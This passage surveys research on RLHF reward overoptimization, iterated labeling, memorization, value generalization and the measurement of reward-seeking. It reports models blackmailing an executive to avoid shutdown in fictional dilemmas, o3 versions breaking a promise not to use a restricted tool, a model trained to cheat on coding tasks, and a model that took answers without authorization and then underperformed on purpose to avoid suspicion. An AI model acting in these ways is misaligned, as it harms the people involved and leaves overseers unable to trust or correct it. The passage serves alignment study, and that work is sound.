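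*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proves a more optimistic result. If the learned reward correlates with the true reward across the starting policy's behaviour, training with a suitable penalty guarantees a minimum improvement in true reward. A stronger correlation allows a weaker penalty. The theory also supports using a χ² penalty on all the situations a policy reaches, not just the actions it takes. This version did better in RLHF and in simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and blood-sugar regulation.

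A penalty of this kind protects best against errors on responses the starting model rarely gives. It protects less against a bad response that the starting model gives often but labelers have rarely compared. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) proves that statistical error can make such poorly covered choices look good, and that keeping a policy close to the starting model does not always prevent it from adopting them. The rare option in Zhu and colleagues' three-option example is one such choice.

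### New labels on the policy's own responses

Another remedy is to have people judge the responses the policy writes after training, retrain the reward model on these judgments, and repeat. In the example, about one in 100 randomly sampled responses is an error, compared with about 97 in 100 responses that each won a best-of-1,000 selection. Labeling the winning responses therefore finds far more of the reward model's errors with the same number of labels.

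Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four rounds of this process. A reward model with seven billion parameters played the part of the labelers, the policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models it trained against had 70 or 160 million. Each round added preferences on 1,000 prompts. The researchers compared the main choices a developer has to make:

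| Choice | Options compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | Latest round only, a sample from all rounds, or everything pooled | Pooling worked best |
| Reward model | Latest only, or several combined by averaging scores, taking the lowest score or averaging weights | Little difference with small reward models; some combinations gained most from larger ones |
| Policy's starting point | The original model, the last policy, or a point between them | The original model was the most reliable |

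New labels prevented much of the decline in true reward. After a single round, true reward fell below zero once the policy had moved far from the original model. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original model stayed above zero at the same distance, even when their reward model had trained only on the latest labels. That reward model had no more data than the first round's, so the improvement came from what the labels covered rather than how many there were. Pooling labels across rounds helped further, probably because each new reward model also trained on the labels that had corrected earlier errors.

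The gains shrank after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth. The distribution of the reward model's scores still drifted from the distribution of true scores when the policy moved beyond the responses in the data. Gao and colleagues had used their formula to predict diminishing returns. If k rounds together cover a fixed distance, the gain over a single round is proportional to log k, so going from one round to two adds more than twice as much as going from three to four.

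Starting each round from the previous round's policy was risky because better reward models often failed to correct a policy that had already been overoptimized. Such a policy's average true reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety in the policy's responses, which leaves few alternatives for later training to reinforce. Restarting from the original model avoids this problem but discards what the earlier policies learned.

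In practice, people provide the new labels, so more rounds of labeling correct the reward model only as far as labelers judge the policy's new responses correctly.

### Text and judgments that reach the policy

A policy might learn the training examples that its reward model has memorized. In *Measuring Memorization in RLHF for Code Completion*, Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2025) tested whether policies reproduce such text. They gave a model the beginning of each of a set of synthetic Python programs. They counted a program as memorized if the model's continuation nearly matched the original and the continuation from a control model that had not trained on the program did not.

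A model fine-tuned directly on the programs memorized 17.6 percent of them. When the programs were used only to train a reward model, a policy trained against that reward model memorized 0.9 percent. A second test used file paths made to look like personal information. The fine-tuned model reproduced them in half of its completions, and the policy never did, although its reward model had clearly learned to score them highly.

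The reward model evidently stored information that didn't reach the policy as text. As with the hidden numbers in the experiment by Tan and colleagues, the policy almost never writes the right text by chance, so training has almost no chance to reinforce it with a high score. Methods that train the policy directly on preference data don't have this barrier. With IPO, models from Google's Gemma family memorized 18 to 20 percent of the programs, but only 0.6 percent of the file paths. The comparison with RLHF isn't exact, because the RLHF policy came from a different model family.

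RLHF can also leave much of a policy's memorized text in place. Of 319 programs a model had memorized in fine-tuning, 43 to 47 percent were still memorized after reinforcement learning on other data. The strength of the penalty had more effect on the file paths. The model reproduced them in 55 percent of completions both before reinforcement learning and after training with a strong penalty, but in only 13 percent after training with a weak one.

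A policy picks up a reward model's mistaken judgments much more easily than the text the reward model memorized. When Pappu and colleagues trained a policy with a very weak penalty, it ended up writing only "#", the character that begins a comment in Python. They suspect the cause was the reward model's training data. The positive examples included lines picked at random from programs in which 40 to 50 percent of the lines were comments, so the reward model probably learned that comments are good. The policy then found the simplest response that satisfied this mistaken rule, without copying any comment from the data.

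A milder case occurred in ChatGPT, which increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces this habit to a reward meant to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality. In 76 percent of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward tended to score responses higher if they contained one of those words. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but two-thirds of its mentions of goblins.

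OpenAI doesn't say why the reward favored these words, so the case isn't evidence that a reward model had memorized anything. It does show how a small error in a reward can affect later training runs. Some of the model's responses became training data for later fine-tuning, and OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the data for GPT-5.5, which had begun training before anyone identified the cause. OpenAI therefore had to filter these words out of its training data as well as remove the faulty reward.

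## How far trained values carry over to new situations

A deployed chatbot gets requests that nobody anticipated when collecting feedback. Unless it has learned general values, its good behaviour on familiar kinds of request is a poor guide to how it will handle new kinds.

### Training on cases and training on reasons

In 2025 Anthropic found that models from across the industry sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, models handling a company's email discovered that they were about to be shut down and that the man in charge of the shutdown was having an affair, and some of them blackmailed him.

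Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, traced the problem to a gap in safety training. The safety data for Anthropic's Claude 4 models was mostly ordinary chat, with almost no examples of the model using tools such as email. The researchers think Claude therefore fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, including science fiction about dangerous AI. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

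The team tested remedies on three dilemmas, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They first trained it on about 10,000 transcripts in which Claude had behaved well in similar dilemmas. For a second dataset, they gave Claude extra instructions while it wrote its responses, such as to oppose deception and think carefully about its role, and deleted the instructions before training. These responses more often explained why the harmful action would be wrong. In a third dataset, the user faces a dilemma and Claude only gives advice.

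| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour in the three dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more data | about 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Every transcript in the first dataset showed the right action in a situation much like the test, yet misbehaviour fell by only seven points. Selecting transcripts by their scores from Anthropic's own reward model worked even worse. The researchers believe this reward model was a poor measure of proper behaviour in such situations, so reinforcement learning against it would presumably not have fixed the problem either.

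The models in the last two rows of the table look equally good, but they differed in a separate automated audit that covered a wider range of misbehaviour. Training on similar dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour in the audit, while the model trained on advice had the best overall result. Anthropic saw a similar pattern in a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it had trained on artificial dilemmas. The model almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and the Claude 4.6 models.

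Many rules would produce a refusal to blackmail someone, and preference labels have the same weakness. The model might be respecting the person's privacy, avoiding drastic actions in general, or ignoring any email that looks like bait. An explanation of the refusal excludes some of these rules, which would explain why the second dataset worked so much better than the first.

The experiments don't fully separate the effect of giving reasons from the effect of other improvements in quality, though. In the last step of making the advice dataset, Claude rewrote each response to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19 percent instead of about 1 percent. The rewriting may have improved the advice itself as well as the reasons given for it. Kutasov and colleagues say that teaching principles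 and demonstrating good behaviour together seems to work best.

### Knowing a value and acting on it

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. Training on a large, well-made set of these lowered the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. Anthropic's *Model Spec Midtraining* reports that teaching a model the content of a document like the constitution also improves how it generalizes from later alignment training.

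A model might memorize the constitution without acting on it. To check this, the researchers compared models trained on different amounts and mixtures of documents. The models that recalled more of the constitution also gave better answers to open questions about values and blackmailed people less often, so training must have taught them more than how to recite the text.

Other results from the same work show that a model's behaviour can still fail to match what it knows. Reinforcement learning improved the models' recall of the constitution but not their answers to open questions. Models also answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe. This difference remained in the released model Claude Opus 4.5.

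Anthropic has used the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* in every released model since Opus 4.5 and has seen improvements, but Kutasov and colleagues say the methods are not enough on their own to make a model's values reliable. Their tests covered a limited set of situations, and they can't rule out others in which Claude would do harm. They also have no systematic evidence on whether the methods will work as well on more capable models.

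### A rule that no feedback contradicts

A model can also behave well in training because it has learned to seek high scores from its grader, the person or program that rates its responses. In RLHF, the grader is a reward model trained on human labelers' judgments.

In the company's data, the 300 exceptions count against the length rule. But suppose a network learns to predict which answer the labelers will mark and chooses that one. If the labelers always mark the more honest answer, this rule and honesty both match every label. If the labelers choose the longer answer in the exceptions, honesty no longer matches every label, but the rule of pleasing the labelers still does. No possible set of labels counts against it, because it is defined by the labels. More feedback can only confirm the rule, and every predictable mistake by the labelers counts in its favour. (Random mistakes don't, because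 no model can predict them on new pairs.)

The usual way to fix a shortcut is to add examples in which it gives the wrong answer, but no such examples exist when the shortcut is pleasing the grader. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, warn that training a grader-pleasing model to stop misbehaving may only teach it what the grader wants in that situation. They call a model reward-seeking only if it represents the grader in some way and acts on its beliefs about the grader. A model can earn high rewards without doing this, as the video-game agent did by running to the end of the level.

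Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) argues that reward is only one of several similar goals a model could learn, and that some of the others are at least as plausible. Any goal that leads the model to do whatever training rewards poses much the same problem for feedback.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A reward-seeking model and a well-meaning one act alike whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues trained a model on fake articles and textbook passages they had written, in which what the model's graders reward conflicts with what its users or developers want. Putting these claims in a prompt would not have worked well, since a capable model might disbelieve them or recognize a test.

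One experiment used two ways of building a list in the programming language Python: for-loops and the more compact list comprehensions. One copy of a model learned that graders reward comprehensions while users prefer for-loops, and a second copy learned the reverse. A companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), defines the measure as

grader gap = rate of comprehensions if the grader wants them − rate of comprehensions if the grader wants for-loops

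"Rate" means how often the model uses comprehensions rather than for-loops. A model that always follows the grader has a gap of 100 percentage points, and one that always follows the user has a gap of −100. Articles about comprehensions could make a model use them more just by mentioning them so often. Comparing two copies largely cancels this effect, because it is about the same in both.

The researchers applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run, which was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users and developers. When the conflict was between two other authorities, such as users and an invented EU regulation, the average gap changed comparatively little. The models had therefore become more responsive to graders in particular,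 though the strength of the trend varied between tests.

In another test, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but can't finish its task without that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
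| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke the promise nearly 87 percent of the time before it read any fake documents, so the documents didn't teach it to be dishonest. It became honest once it believed that the grader rewards honesty. If the model assumes that an ordinary honesty test rewards honest answers, the test can't distinguish honesty that depends on the grader from honesty that doesn't.

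The measure also gave sensible results on models whose tendencies the researchers already knew. Redwood Research had trained a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to cheat on coding tasks for a higher reward. The cheating version's average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. A version of another model, Kimi K2.5, had developed a weaker tendency to cheat, and its gap grew much less.

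The gap may not grow during training in every model. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce the result on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was one person's course project on a different model, so it doesn't overturn the o3 result, but it suggests that the outcome depends on the model or on how developers train it.

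### How traits spread during reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can make a trait more common even if nobody meant to reward it. Suppose a grader checks only whether a program works, and the model's boastful responses happen to contain working programs more often than its modest ones. Training makes the successful responses more likely, and boasting spreads with them. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, call this hitchhiking and describe it with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form,

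change in a trait's average ∝ covariance of the trait with advantage

A response's advantage is how far its score exceeds the average for the same prompt. For a trait that a response either has or lacks, the covariance equals the share of responses that have the trait times their average advantage. If 20 percent of responses boast and their average advantage is 0.1, the covariance is 0.02. If only 1 percent boast, with the same average advantage, the covariance is 0.001, so a rare trait spreads slowly at first. Soubki and colleagues found that the equation's estimates closely tracked how traits changed in language models during reinforcement learning.

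The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses the same product to predict how reinforcement learning will change a model that has learned to imitate sample answers. A behaviour's prevalence before reinforcement learning helped predict its prevalence afterwards, but the two could differ dramatically. Predictions were more accurate when they combined initial prevalence with the behaviour's advantage under the reward.

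Researchers from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research developed a broader framework called trait selection decomposition. It is meant to measure the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that developers can act on the cause of a bad trait (Apollo Research, *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, 2026). Variety in the training tasks may be one such pressure. *Physics of RL*, a post that studies a toy mathematical model, hypothesizes that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

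The formula from the Beam report shows how this could happen. Suppose training is divided equally among K kinds of task. Each kind has its own trick, which appears in 5 percent of the model's responses to that kind and is useless elsewhere. A general strategy, working out what the grader rewards, is equally useful in every task but appears in only 0.1 percent of responses. While the model trains on one kind of task, that kind's trick grows 50 times as fast as the general strategy. But each trick grows only during its own 1/K of training, whereas the general strategy grows throughout. Overall, each trick grows five times as fast as the general strategy if there are 10 kinds of task, but only half as fast if there are 100.

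The two are level at K = 50, the ratio of their starting frequencies. If the general strategy were ten times rarer, it would need ten times as many kinds of task to draw level. Similarly, in the toy model in *Physics of RL*, more varied training can offset a lower starting probability of reward-seeking. The K = 50 calculation assumes that practising the general strategy in one task makes it more likely in all the others. If the model learns the strategy separately for each task, variety gives the strategy no advantage.

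### What variety in the data can and can't fix

Varied training data helps a model learn good general values for the same reason. Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions and more complex background instructions to chat training in which users make harmful requests. The requests stayed the same and the tools were never useful for answering them, yet the model improved faster on the dilemmas, by a small but significant amount. A habit of refusing only in plain chats no longer fit all of the training data, which favored a more general rule.

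Diversifying training data, as is usually advised, helps keep a model from learning a rule that works only in some situations, such as scoring answers by length. It doesn't keep the model from learning to please the grader, which works in every situation, and may even make that more likely.

Which general strategy spreads most then depends on how common each one is at the start and how much reward it earns. Honesty and grader-pleasing earn the same reward where the grader is right, but grader-pleasing earns more where the grader makes predictable mistakes. Developers can therefore try to make the grader's mistakes rarer, or make good values more common before reinforcement learning begins. Training on the constitution documents does the latter, and Kutasov and colleagues found that its benefits lasted through reinforcement learning on tasks that rewarded harmless behaviour. They don't expect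 the documents to be enough where training rewards cheating, and say developers also need to make rewards consistent with the constitution.

### Testing a model that suspects a test

Developers check for all these problems by observing models in invented situations, but capable models increasingly recognize that they are being tested. OpenAI says that this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recounts that when Anthropic ran its existing tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misbehaviour unexpectedly dropped to zero. The researcher Neel Nanda explains in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, that the model had become much better at realizing when it was being tested. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic responded by altering the model's internal activity to suppress this awareness during an audit before release.

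Sonnet 4.5 was also one of the two released models that Anthropic trained on artificial dilemmas. It may have learned from thousands of these examples what a test looks like as well as how to behave in one, though it could have learned this in other ways.

According to OpenAI, models also appear to become more aware of their situation as they become more capable. This can make a test result that shows no problems much less informative.

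Suppose testers run 1,000 cases and see no misbehaviour, but the model mentions suspecting a test in 960 of them. If suspicion doesn't change its behaviour, the testers can be 95 percent confident that it misbehaves less than 0.3 percent of the time. If suspicion does change its behaviour, only the other 40 cases are informative, and the limit rises to about 7 percent. A model that suspects a test may not act on that suspicion, so the right limit may lie anywhere between the two. It could also be higher than 7 percent, because the model may have suspected a test in some of the 40 cases without mentioning it.

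Some models have also acted to avoid looking suspicious. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's documentation in which a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers for a task. It then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

Using fake documents reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. In one example, a model concluded that it should side with users because graders would reward that. In another, a model thought the stated grader preference was a trap and followed its developers instead. Both would count as siding against the grader. A large grader gap is therefore good evidence of reward-seeking, but a small one could come from a model that doesn't care about graders or from one that has recognized the test and is trying to pass it.
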